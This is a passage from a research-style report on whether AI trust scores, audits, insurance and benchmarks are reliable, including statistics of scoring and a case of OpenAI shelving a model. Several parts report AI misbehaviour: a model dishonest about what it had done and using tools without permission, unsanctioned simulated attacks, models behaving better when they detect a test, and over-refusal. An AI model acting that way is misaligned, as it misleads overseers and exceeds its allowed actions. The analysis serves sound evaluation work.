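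The Gujarat trial supports Weil's worry, since the auditors were licensed and the threat of losing a license didn't keep them honest. But it also weakens his conclusion. The pollution board had a second group of competent people, with no prospect of working for the same plants, repeat a fifth of the readings, so it didn't need enough expertise to judge every audit itself. A government could buy that service for AI much more easily than it could build a full inspection agency. The licensed-verifier model could probably be repaired if the licensing body also assigned the verifiers and paid for the repeat tests, though developers would then lose the choice of verifier that makes the model attractive to them.

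### Insurers as the check

Weil, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, would require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers have a reason to estimate risk accurately because they pay claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. An insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would and make coverage conditional on safety fixes. The government would only have to set the amount of coverage and make sure insurers could pay.

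Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests consumer products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for fires caused by faulty wiring. Manufacturers pay UL today, but Weil thinks this still works because buyers want products that won't hurt them. His explanation is a useful answer to a comparison in Fortune (2026), where Miles Brundage points to independent safety tests on vacuum cleaner batteries. The person at risk from a vacuum cleaner's battery is its owner, whereas an AI system can harm people who never bought it, just as a textile plant can pollute the water of people downstream who aren't its customers.

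Insurance resembles paying auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, but the penalty for a mistake comes much later. An auditor there could lose income within a year for a wrong reading, even if the pollution made no one ill. An insurer loses money only after somebody suffers harm, traces it to the AI system and wins a claim. Until then, a lenient insurer looks the same as a good one and may win more customers.

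Insurers may also struggle to find out what they are covering. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks, including satellites and nuclear reactors, before they had loss records, and that a legal requirement would create demand that the market won't produce by itself. He may be right about demand, but a requirement alone wouldn't let insurers inspect their customers' systems.

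Weil concedes that insurance can't price the largest disasters. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and its insurer has $500 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer can lose at most $500 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A premium based on that loss would reflect only a twentieth of the expected damage. Weil would keep public oversight for such cases, make insurers publish their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. For ordinary harms, insurers could be good candidates to commission audits, because they lose money when an assessor is too lenient. Someone would still have to repeat the tests, at least until there were enough claims to tell careful insurers from careless ones.

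Companies that deploy AI don't have to wait for any of these laws. Brundage and colleagues mention that business customers in high-stakes sectors could also fund auditors. A group of hospitals or banks could pool money to hire an assessor, chosen by lot, for each system they were considering, and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. The vendor would have to agree to give both teams access, and a group of fifty hospitals might be able to insist on this when a single hospital probably couldn't.

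## Tests of whether AI scores measure what they claim

Repeating a test can expose an assessor who invented the result, as it did in Gujarat, but it can't reveal that a score is badly designed, because a second team that follows the same method honestly will get the same misleading figure. Someone also has to check the method, and the arithmetic is the easiest part to check.

### What a composite hides

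Suppose an AI system scores 90 on five of RiskRubric's six pillars and 40 on Security. If the composite is a plain weighted average, the system gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5 under the first version's weights. Under the second version's weights, it gets 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 40 = 80, although its security is no better. Both scores exceed the minimum of 75 that Hugging Face suggested. A system that scores 90 on the other five pillars could meet that minimum with a Security score of 30 under the first version's weights and 15 under the second version's.

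RiskRubric's actual calculation is probably more complicated. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes scores that depend on impact, likelihood and attack success rates, with normalization and "dynamic risk weighting". Catteddu says the scoring also varies with the type of service. CSA's summary of the method doesn't give the equation, so the actual composite for this system could be higher or lower than 80. The table shows how much the choice of equation can matter.

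| Way of combining the six scores | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Lowest pillar | 40 | 40 |

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) recommends rating how well a company governs its AI with a geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. This keeps strength in other areas from making up for a missing essential. In an example with invented numbers, human oversight falls to zero while the other five dimensions stay at 0.9. An arithmetic version of the score drops only from 0.81 to 0.675, while the geometric version drops to 0.

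The geometric mean protects strongly against a low pillar score only when that score is near zero. For the system with 40 on Security, the geometric mean is 4 points below the weighted average under the first weights. Under the second weights, it is 3.5 points below and still clears 75. If Security fell to 5, the average under the second weights would be 73 and the geometric mean about 50. A company that worries about bad security, not just absent security, needs a separate minimum for that pillar.

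Using the lowest pillar as the overall score is stricter, but it treats a system that scores 40 on one pillar the same as a system that scores 40 on all six. It also tends to understate the overall score because of measurement error. If a system's true score is 90 on every pillar and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest of the six scores will average about 87.5.

Rankings of real models can reverse in the same way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists an average of 0.93 for OpenAI's model and 0.90 for Anthropic's, but on content safety alone, Anthropic's model scores 0.88 and OpenAI's 0.83. A company building a chatbot for teenagers might reasonably choose Anthropic's model despite its lower average.

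### Sampling error

RiskRubric's engine sends each model more than 200 adversarial prompts, according to Sima. Suppose a model resists 190 out of 200, a pass rate of 95 percent. A fresh set of 200 similar prompts would probably give a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures how far such rates typically stray:

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 1.5 percentage points

The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true pass rate is probably between 92 and 98 percent. A competitor that scores 94 or 96 could be better, worse or the same. If the two models are tested on separate sets of prompts, their rates have to differ by about 4 points before luck is an unlikely explanation. A tester would need about 8,000 prompts for each model to reliably tell a 95 percent pass rate from a 94 percent one.

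Testing two models on the same prompts helps show whether a gap between their scores is luck. Suppose one fails 10 prompts and the other fails 16. If the second model fails the same 10 and 6 more, luck alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3 percent of the time. If the models have no failures in common, the gap could easily be luck. To tell these cases apart, a buyer needs the result for each prompt, which a report card doesn't contain.

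A pillar score may be less precise than the composite. If only 50 of the prompts concern privacy, the margin on the privacy score is about 6 points instead of 3. Even a perfect score has a margin, since a model that resists all 200 prompts could still fail up to about 1.5 percent of the time. By the same calculation, a vendor that claims fewer than one severe error in 100,000, as Pieces Technologies did for its medical summaries, would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support the claim.

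Attackers also get more than one try. If 5 percent of attacks work and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Whether a 95 percent pass rate is good enough therefore depends on how many attempts the deployer's system would allow.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank models by resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a November 2026 version, the scores in third to eighth place range from 93.31 to 92.00, and sixth and seventh place are 0.01 apart. The leaderboard shows no margins of error. If the index behaved like a simple pass rate, even 10,000 attacks per model would leave a margin of about half a point, so a gap of 0.01 would be too small to show which model is more resistant.

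Benchmark studies usually leave out the margin of error. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately on a sample they coded twice, so the percentage is approximate, but there is little doubt that it is low.

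### Risk matrices

Ratings in words avoid the false precision of a figure like 92.31, but they can have logical faults of their own. Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. An assessor labels a hazard on both scales and reads the overall rating from the cell where they meet. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that this procedure can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

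A grid with two levels each for likelihood and severity might count a yearly chance above 10 percent as likely and a loss above $1 million as severe. A hazard that is both likely and severe is rated "high", and one that is only likely or only severe is rated "medium". A chatbot with an 11 percent chance of causing a $1.1 million loss is then rated "high", with an expected loss of $121,000. Another with a 9 percent chance of causing a $9 million loss is rated "medium", although its expected loss is $810,000, nearly seven times as much.

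Extra rows and columns make such reversals rarer but don't remove them. Cox calculates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They do worst when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones serious, a common pattern in security. Cox shows that a matrix can then be worse than choosing at random. For example, suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5, and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated "medium", with a risk of 0.09, while a hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated "low" even though its risk is higher, at 0.14.

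A matrix can still be a sensible first filter when nobody has numbers. If an assessor has a measured attack success rate and an estimate of the loss, multiplying them directly avoids the reversals and keeps information that would be lost by turning them into labels. RiskRubric also starts from impact and likelihood, so it matters whether its scanners multiply measured quantities or combine labels.

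### Whether a test matches its name

Adding prompts to a test makes its estimate more precise but doesn't ensure construct validity, which means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4 percent came with evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions covered concepts that people disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better.

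Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what they claim by running 53 models on 56 of them. (This Desai is a researcher at the University of Michigan, not the head of Schellman.) The study's reasoning, which comes from psychology, is that two good tests of the same quality should rank the models in a similar order and agree more with each other than with tests of something else.

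Model rankings correlated well between tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, but about as well between tests of different capabilities as between tests of the same one. Correlations were much weaker for safety tests, and often near zero or negative among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for detecting unsafe content and for bias. A model's rank on one bias test may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on another.

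BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. They also found that developers often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model. A vendor could therefore improve its model's bias score by improving the model's reasoning, even if the model remained just as biased.

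Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format (multiple choice, exact answers or an AI judge) predicted agreement between two tests better than sharing a subject. When they divided the tests only into those with an AI judge and those without, subject no longer helped predict agreement. An AI judge may still be a good one, and *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* describes how Aymara AI checked its judge against human ratings. But two tests with AI judges may agree partly because the judges favor similar answers.

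Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are badly made. Safety may have many separate parts, as health does, and good tests of eyesight and hearing needn't rank people in the same order. This argument defends the individual tests better than it defends a composite score, because a buyer can learn little about any part of safety from a single average if the parts are largely unrelated.

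Some parts of a trust score can conflict. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a score that counts only correct refusals favors a model that refuses every request. A deployer who picks the top scorer may end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a weed.

These findings raise doubts about Credo AI's Model Trust Scores. A language model chooses the weights from descriptions of the benchmarks, so it may treat BBQ as a test of bias because it is described as one, whether or not it measures bias well. Credo AI also estimates missing results from results on other tests, but results on one safety test often don't predict results on another.

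### Agents, flawed questions and worn-out tests

An AI agent may complete a task once and fail it on the next run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. They also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased.

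The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and these scores are averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36 for that task. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails. A buyer who sees a consistency score of 0.95 therefore has to look at accuracy as well.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would get a good average. They report safety separately, multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts 0.25 and a serious one counts 1. An agent with a serious violation in one of 100 tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as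 an agent with minor violations in four, though few managers would consider the two equal if the serious violation sent a customer's bank details to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues suggest treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint, which works better if the company looks at serious violations separately.

Test questions can also be wrong. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service simulation, one of the two benchmarks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Scores were higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50. Agents also looked better at judging their own performance, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers wrong.

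Even a good test can become less informative over time. Developers train models on text that may include the questions, or improve the models until nearly all of them pass. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Issuers can slow this decline by keeping questions secret and replacing them, but this makes the score harder for outsiders to check. A model may also recognize a test and behave better during it than it would with customers. Detecting this difference is even harder, because the evidence has to come from situations that the model takes for real use.

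### When raters disagree

The best study of disagreement between raters comes from finance, where several firms rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance and investors use the ratings to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these raters and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. It sorted their indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts: scope, measurement and weights. Scope is what a rater includes, such as whether it considers lobbying. Measurement is how it assesses an item, for example judging labor practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits. Weights are how much each item contributes to the overall rating.

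An invented AI example shows how the split works. One rater scores a model 90 on security and 80 on privacy and averages them to 85. Another scores it 70 on security, 80 on privacy and 40 on transparency, counts security double, and gets 65. Replacing the first rater's security score with the second's lowers the first rater's result by 10 points, to 75. Adding transparency with equal weight lowers it by another 11.7, and switching to the second rater's weights raises it by 1.7, to 65. The size of each change depends somewhat on the order of the steps.

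In the ESG ratings, measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for only 6 percent. How raters test Security may therefore matter more than whether it counts for 20 or 25 percent. Version 2 of RiskRubric gives all its scanners the same pillars and weights. If AI raters disagree for the same reasons as ESG raters, that would leave measurement, the largest source of disagreement, in place. AI raters have an advantage because they can run the same experiment, whereas ESG raters often have to interpret what companies choose to disclose.

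No published study appears to have compared the composite trust scores that different commercial issuers give the same AI systems. The issuers' methods differ enough that buyers should expect disagreement. F5 Labs' index covers attacks on a model's safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of dangerous behavior. Lower scores are safer on its scale of 0 to 100, the reverse of RiskRubric's scale. Enkrypt AI's *Safety Leaderboard* includes a score that weights risks by their place in a published top ten, from 10 for first place to 1 for last. A ranking doesn't measure how much bigger one risk is than another, so the factor of ten is Enkrypt AI's own assumption.

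Comparisons of individual safety tests for agents are the closest substitute. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 40 such benchmarks and compares how four of them rank 12 models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. A value of 1 means all the rankings match, and four random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. The four tests covered different risks, including harmful requests and hidden instructions in documents. Much of the disagreement may therefore be what Berg and colleagues call scope, and each test could be accurate for the risks it covers.

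Twelve models is also a small sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict when tested on seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The three benchmarks still ranked the 18 models differently, so a company can't use one of these scores in place of another. One benchmark, AgentHarm, agreed fairly well with a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, probably because both measure how often a model complies with harmful requests.

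The same set of tests can rank models differently depending on how the results are scored. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under various scoring arrangements. The clearly safe and clearly unsafe models mostly kept their places, but models in the middle moved, one by as many as nine places. If an organization sets its minimum score near the middle of the field, whether a model passes will often depend as much on the scoring arrangement as on the model.

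The same researchers compared how closely different benchmarks agreed on one type of harm with how closely a single benchmark's scores agreed across types. Agreement between benchmarks was stronger in only four of ten harm categories. Berg and colleagues found a similar pattern in ESG ratings, where a rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. Good scores in several categories are therefore weaker evidence when they all come from one rater than when they come from several.

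Part of the disagreement is about values, and better measurement won't remove it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that capability tests describe how well a model performs, while safety tests also require judgments about what is acceptable. For example, two careful raters can disagree over whether the same answer about drug doses helped a nurse or endangered a teenager.

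### Vendors' figures and outside tests

A model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was less accurate in an outside test than its vendor had reported. The vendor, Epic, included the model in the patient-record software it supplies to many American hospitals. Epic reported AUCs, a measure of ranking accuracy, of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

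At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts could have most helped the patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of these patients, equal to 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair for the alerts, since a lower threshold would have caught more cases, though with more false alarms. But changing the threshold can't change the AUC, which depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. The gap in AUC more likely came from differences in the patients, the records and the definition of when sepsis begins. The study covered only one hospital system, so its results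 may not hold elsewhere, but hospitals had been using the model with no independent evidence that it worked for them.

STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that Epic later changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training is a sensible remedy, but it makes any national accuracy figure less useful to a buyer, because hospitals that train the model on different patients will have different models under the same name. Each hospital's version needs its own test.

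Vendors and outside testers can also disagree about which version of a product to test. Suppose a nonprofit asks a chatbot how to vote and gets many wrong answers. The vendor replies that the testers used the developer interface instead of the public website, so some safeguards were inactive. The nonprofit can check this by asking the same questions on the website.

If the error rate on the public website is about the same as through the developer interface, the vendor's objection explains few of the errors. But the right test depends on who will use the score. Voters use the website, so its results matter most to them. A company that builds its own product on the same model would probably use the developer interface and would have to supply any missing safeguards itself, so a good score from the public website could mislead it.

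### The configuration behind a score

A score applies to the configuration the tester used, including the model version, settings, instructions, connected tools and filters. Published tables often give only a name. The Future of Life Institute's table has one column per company, but the result under Z.ai is for GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version of the company's main model, in a compressed format. F5 Labs' score of 92.30 is for "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort", so it may not hold for a customer who chooses a lower effort setting.

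Small differences in how testers ask the questions can also affect rankings. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with a Stanford project's rankings on the same benchmarks. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others the average was only 0.25, probably because Stanford had shown the models example answers first and Desai and colleagues had not. Only three models appeared in both sets, so these correlations are very rough.

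After an update, someone has to decide whether the old score still applies. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients. During an outbreak, the supplier retrains it every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The supplier insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable. Many doctors disagree and want a new assessment. The supplier has licensed the system to twelve institutions, and if others also make local changes, one certificate could soon cover twelve different systems.

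Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the list of properties its supplier has promised, and its level of performance on that list. By this rule the hospital's system has changed, because the new fairness rules alter the promises even if accuracy stays the same. The rule also applies to two versions sold at the same time. In Ferrario's other case, an airport authority compares two face-recognition systems that differ mainly in speed. Whether they count as the same system depends on whether speed is one of the promised properties.

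Checking whether a model performs equally well after an update is more useful than checking whether the product name has changed, but the requirement of equal performance needs a tolerance, because two tests of an unchanged model will rarely give exactly the same figure. With 200 new prompts in each test, a fall from 95 to 93 percent is no reason to think the model has changed, but a fall to 88 percent is. The deployer should choose the tolerance before the update, because afterwards people will want to keep a system that is already working.

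## Surveys and cases of how organizations use scores

Most of what researchers know about how deployers use scores day to day comes from asking them. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about AI benchmarks, the published tests that feed many trust scores. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. The researchers found them through professional networks, social media and other interviewees' recommendations, so the sample probably leans toward people with strong opinions about benchmarks. The interviews took place in September 2024, before RiskRubric or Credo AI's Model Trust Scores existed.

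### Low scores and high scores

All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough to use. A poor result was more likely to rule a model out than a good result was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very bad score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist who worked on products said he got "very nervous" when people used a benchmark to argue that a model was ready to launch.

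This asymmetry can be rational. In the earlier example of a mediocre test, a pass lowered the chance of failure from 8 percent to 3.7 percent, while a fail raised it to 34 percent. But a manager worried about blame would behave the same way, because ignoring a bad score is hard to defend afterwards, and the two motives can't be told apart from the interviews.

They also provide less evidence about deployment than about development. The engineer who spoke of a hammer blow worked in research. A software developer on the product side had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, and had only seen people make minor changes to the code. The nervous scientist said that when scores fell, his colleagues looked for the mistake, and some worked late to get a different version of the model in before the release. The score improved the product in such cases, but an approval file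 that holds only the final version's result would not show the improvement. Trying version after version also makes a lucky pass more likely, as when a vendor shows only the best of three tests.

One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to tell which of two people is healthier. Another interviewee's company defined safety by its own policy, so no public test could measure it. Many interviewees were therefore building their own tests, and one company relied on manual checks because the improvements its customers cared about were too subtle for automated tests. Manual testing is expensive, though, and the model's own developers most often did it.

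### Local testing and procurement

Nong and colleagues' 2025 study used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey to measure how often about 2,400 American hospitals tested predictive models themselves. Sixty-five percent of the hospitals reported using such models, mostly from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Of those, 61 percent had checked their models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals that hadn't done these checks relied on someone else's figures or had none. A vendor's accuracy figure can differ greatly from local results, as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model showed.

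The true shares may be lower, since hospitals look better if they report testing their models. We also can't tell from the answers how thorough the tests were or whether a bad result ever stopped a hospital from using a model. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test. A small independent hospital would therefore gain the most from a reliable outside score but is also the least able to check whether it is reliable.

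A city without testing staff also has to rely largely on documents from the vendor, including any trust score the vendor commissioned. Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI systems outside their conventional procurement process. A minimum trust score in a city's tender documents would not apply to those systems.

Even in a formal tender, a score may carry little weight. Suppose a city awards up to 40 points for price and up to 10 for safety, and two bidders tie on all other criteria. A safety score of 90 earns one bidder 9 points, and a score of 60 earns the other 6. If the safer system costs 10 percent more, a common formula gives it 36.4 points for price and its competitor 40. The less safe system wins by 46 points to 45.4 on price and safety combined, and the city can truthfully say it considered safety. To learn whether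 the safety score affected the purchase, an auditor would have to recalculate the result without it and see whether the winner changes.

### How organizations establish trust without grades

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. The interviewees' employers included banks, government bodies, software companies and makers of safety-critical equipment. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, consistently, and nothing else. They differed on how to establish that a system is trustworthy, and the researchers sorted their answers into four approaches.

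Some organizations judge a system by its results. A company that sells crew-planning software to airlines learns quickly when something is wrong, because thousands of flight crew examine each schedule and complain about it. This approach works badly when errors go unnoticed or a single error could be catastrophic.

Others depend on staged engineering tests. A consultant on underwater vehicles described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the tests. The vehicle "went rogue" in a controlled trial, and its fail-safe had to stop it. The earlier test results were probably sound, but they applied to the vehicle when it had less autonomy.

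In a third approach, organizations accept that outputs will vary, set a margin of error and watch for drift. In the fourth, they treat the model as untrustworthy and limit what it can access. A national government's digital platform, for example, masks personal data so that the model never receives it. About 94 percent of its development staff use generative AI daily, although the platform's policies are still being written.

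None of these four approaches depends on an outside grade. That is weak evidence that grades are unimportant, because the study was about building software with AI, and a study of purchasing departments might have found more use of them. But the approaches suggest when a grade would be useful. RiskRubric's Privacy score would matter little to the government platform, since the model has no raw personal data to leak. The airline supplier could use a grade before launch, when it has no complaints to learn from, and should give it less weight as results come in.

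For some uses, no grade could provide enough assurance. A software architect for driver-assistance systems works toward a limit of one failure per 100 million hours. To support a claim of meeting that limit with testing alone, a company would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. The architect said that, except for very limited uses, "we don't have trustworthiness at all."

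Two of the study's researchers, Bosch and Olsson, had previously ranked organizations on a single composite scale with five levels of maturity. After these interviews, the team concluded that one scale hides more than it shows and replaced it with eight, including how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it. A higher level isn't necessarily better. Bosch and colleagues propose that safety depends on whether the safeguards fit the AI's authority, so modest checks could be enough for a tool that only suggests code but not for an agent that installs it. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

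Several interviewees said that AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to review it. Overworked reviewers have good reason to welcome a score they can read in a second, whether or not it is accurate. Demand for scores may therefore keep growing even without better evidence that they work.

### Issuers' evidence that scores are useful

Issuers claim more for their grades than these interviews support. Reavis writes that RiskRubric turns security "from a bottleneck into an enabler" and gives developers confidence that they are building on a secure foundation. His evidence is the imagined customer chatbot, which involves no real company, no rejected model and no record of whether the chatbot was safe.

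The other issuers' claims have the same gap. Moyal's account of Fortune 100 companies comes closest to evidence of changed decisions, but it doesn't report what happened after those decisions. Credo AI promises faster approvals, which are useful only if the approved systems turn out well. No issuer appears to have published a study that follows deployment decisions from the grade to the outcome.

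Issuers could ask customers for the incident rates of A-rated and C-rated models, but they would have to compare models in similar jobs with similar safeguards. A raw comparison would mislead because companies that follow Moyal's advice will use C-rated models for lower-risk work and add controls. Those models could then cause fewer incidents than A-rated models that handle customers' money, even if the grades are accurate. Issuers would also need to know about the systems that customers rejected.

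### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI recently canceled a release because of measured results. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a model over safety.

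Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, which presumably made it more attractive to sell and its faults more dangerous.

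Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model fell short of its safety bar, but no figure for that bar appears to be public. OpenAI had said that it strengthened its alignment thresholds during a two-week pause in some of its training, after an incident involving Hugging Face. The same results might therefore have passed a few months earlier. The bar could also be lowered, because a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

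Jain's explanation suggests that the comparison with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, mattered a great deal. This matches how Hardy and colleagues' interviewees used scores, but such a comparison depends on how safe the earlier model was, and a successor that merely matched GPT-6 Astra might still not be safe. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. On the day of the shelving, however, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Both findings could be right, because the two sets of tests measured different things and the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

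OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. There appears to be no public record of what the group recommended in this case or whether anyone argued for a release.

Jackson notes that the refusal came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects cynics to call it a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to safety worries. OpenAI's decision to refuse despite these drawbacks is good evidence that test results influenced it. Fear of blame may have influenced it too. After a summer of incidents with AI agents, a failure by a model with poor honesty results on file would have been very hard to excuse. Both the risk itself and the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe for failing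 against advice would have pushed OpenAI to refuse, and one decision can't show which mattered more.

OpenAI had more information and more options than a buyer who reads a vendor's grade. Its researchers knew which behaviors had become worse and could rerun the tests. In a composite score, better results elsewhere might have offset the extra deception. The company could also repair the model, and it said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A buyer who sees a C can add safeguards or choose another model, but usually can't fix the one it was offered.

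The buyer is more independent than OpenAI, though. OpenAI built the model, set the standard, judged the results and would have earned the revenue from a release. A buyer can often switch to another vendor at modest cost. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that governments should make such decisions, because competitors might release models that score just as badly.

OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day of the shelving. A safety case is a structured argument about a system's risks, with evidence for each step, like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Unlike a letter grade, a safety case lets a reader dispute a single step of the reasoning.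 It also takes much longer to read, so managers may be even more tempted to file it without reading it.

### A study that would settle the question

Interviews are a weak way to find out whether scores inform managers' decisions or protect managers from blame. Few people will tell a researcher that they wanted a score on file in case something went wrong, and some may sincerely remember better reasons than they had. Green and Chen's participants did know roughly how much a score had influenced them, but they faced no blame for their answers. Surveys by consultancies that sell AI governance need extra caution because these firms benefit from finding that companies need more of it. Internal approval records would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

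A company with about 20 business units could run a much better study. An outside rater would score every proposed system from the start but keep the scores sealed. A lottery would decide the order in which units begin to see them, with a few starting each quarter. Units still waiting would serve as the comparison for the same months. The comparison matters because AI models keep improving, and in a simple before-and-after study that improvement could look like an effect of the scores.

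The company could also stagger the changes, as Kentucky did, by first showing each unit the scores with no minimum attached and then announcing six months later that a B is good enough. If approvals of B-rated systems rise only after the announcement, new information about the systems can't be the reason, because the approvers already had the scores. They may be seeking protection from blame, or they may have learned how much risk the company accepts.

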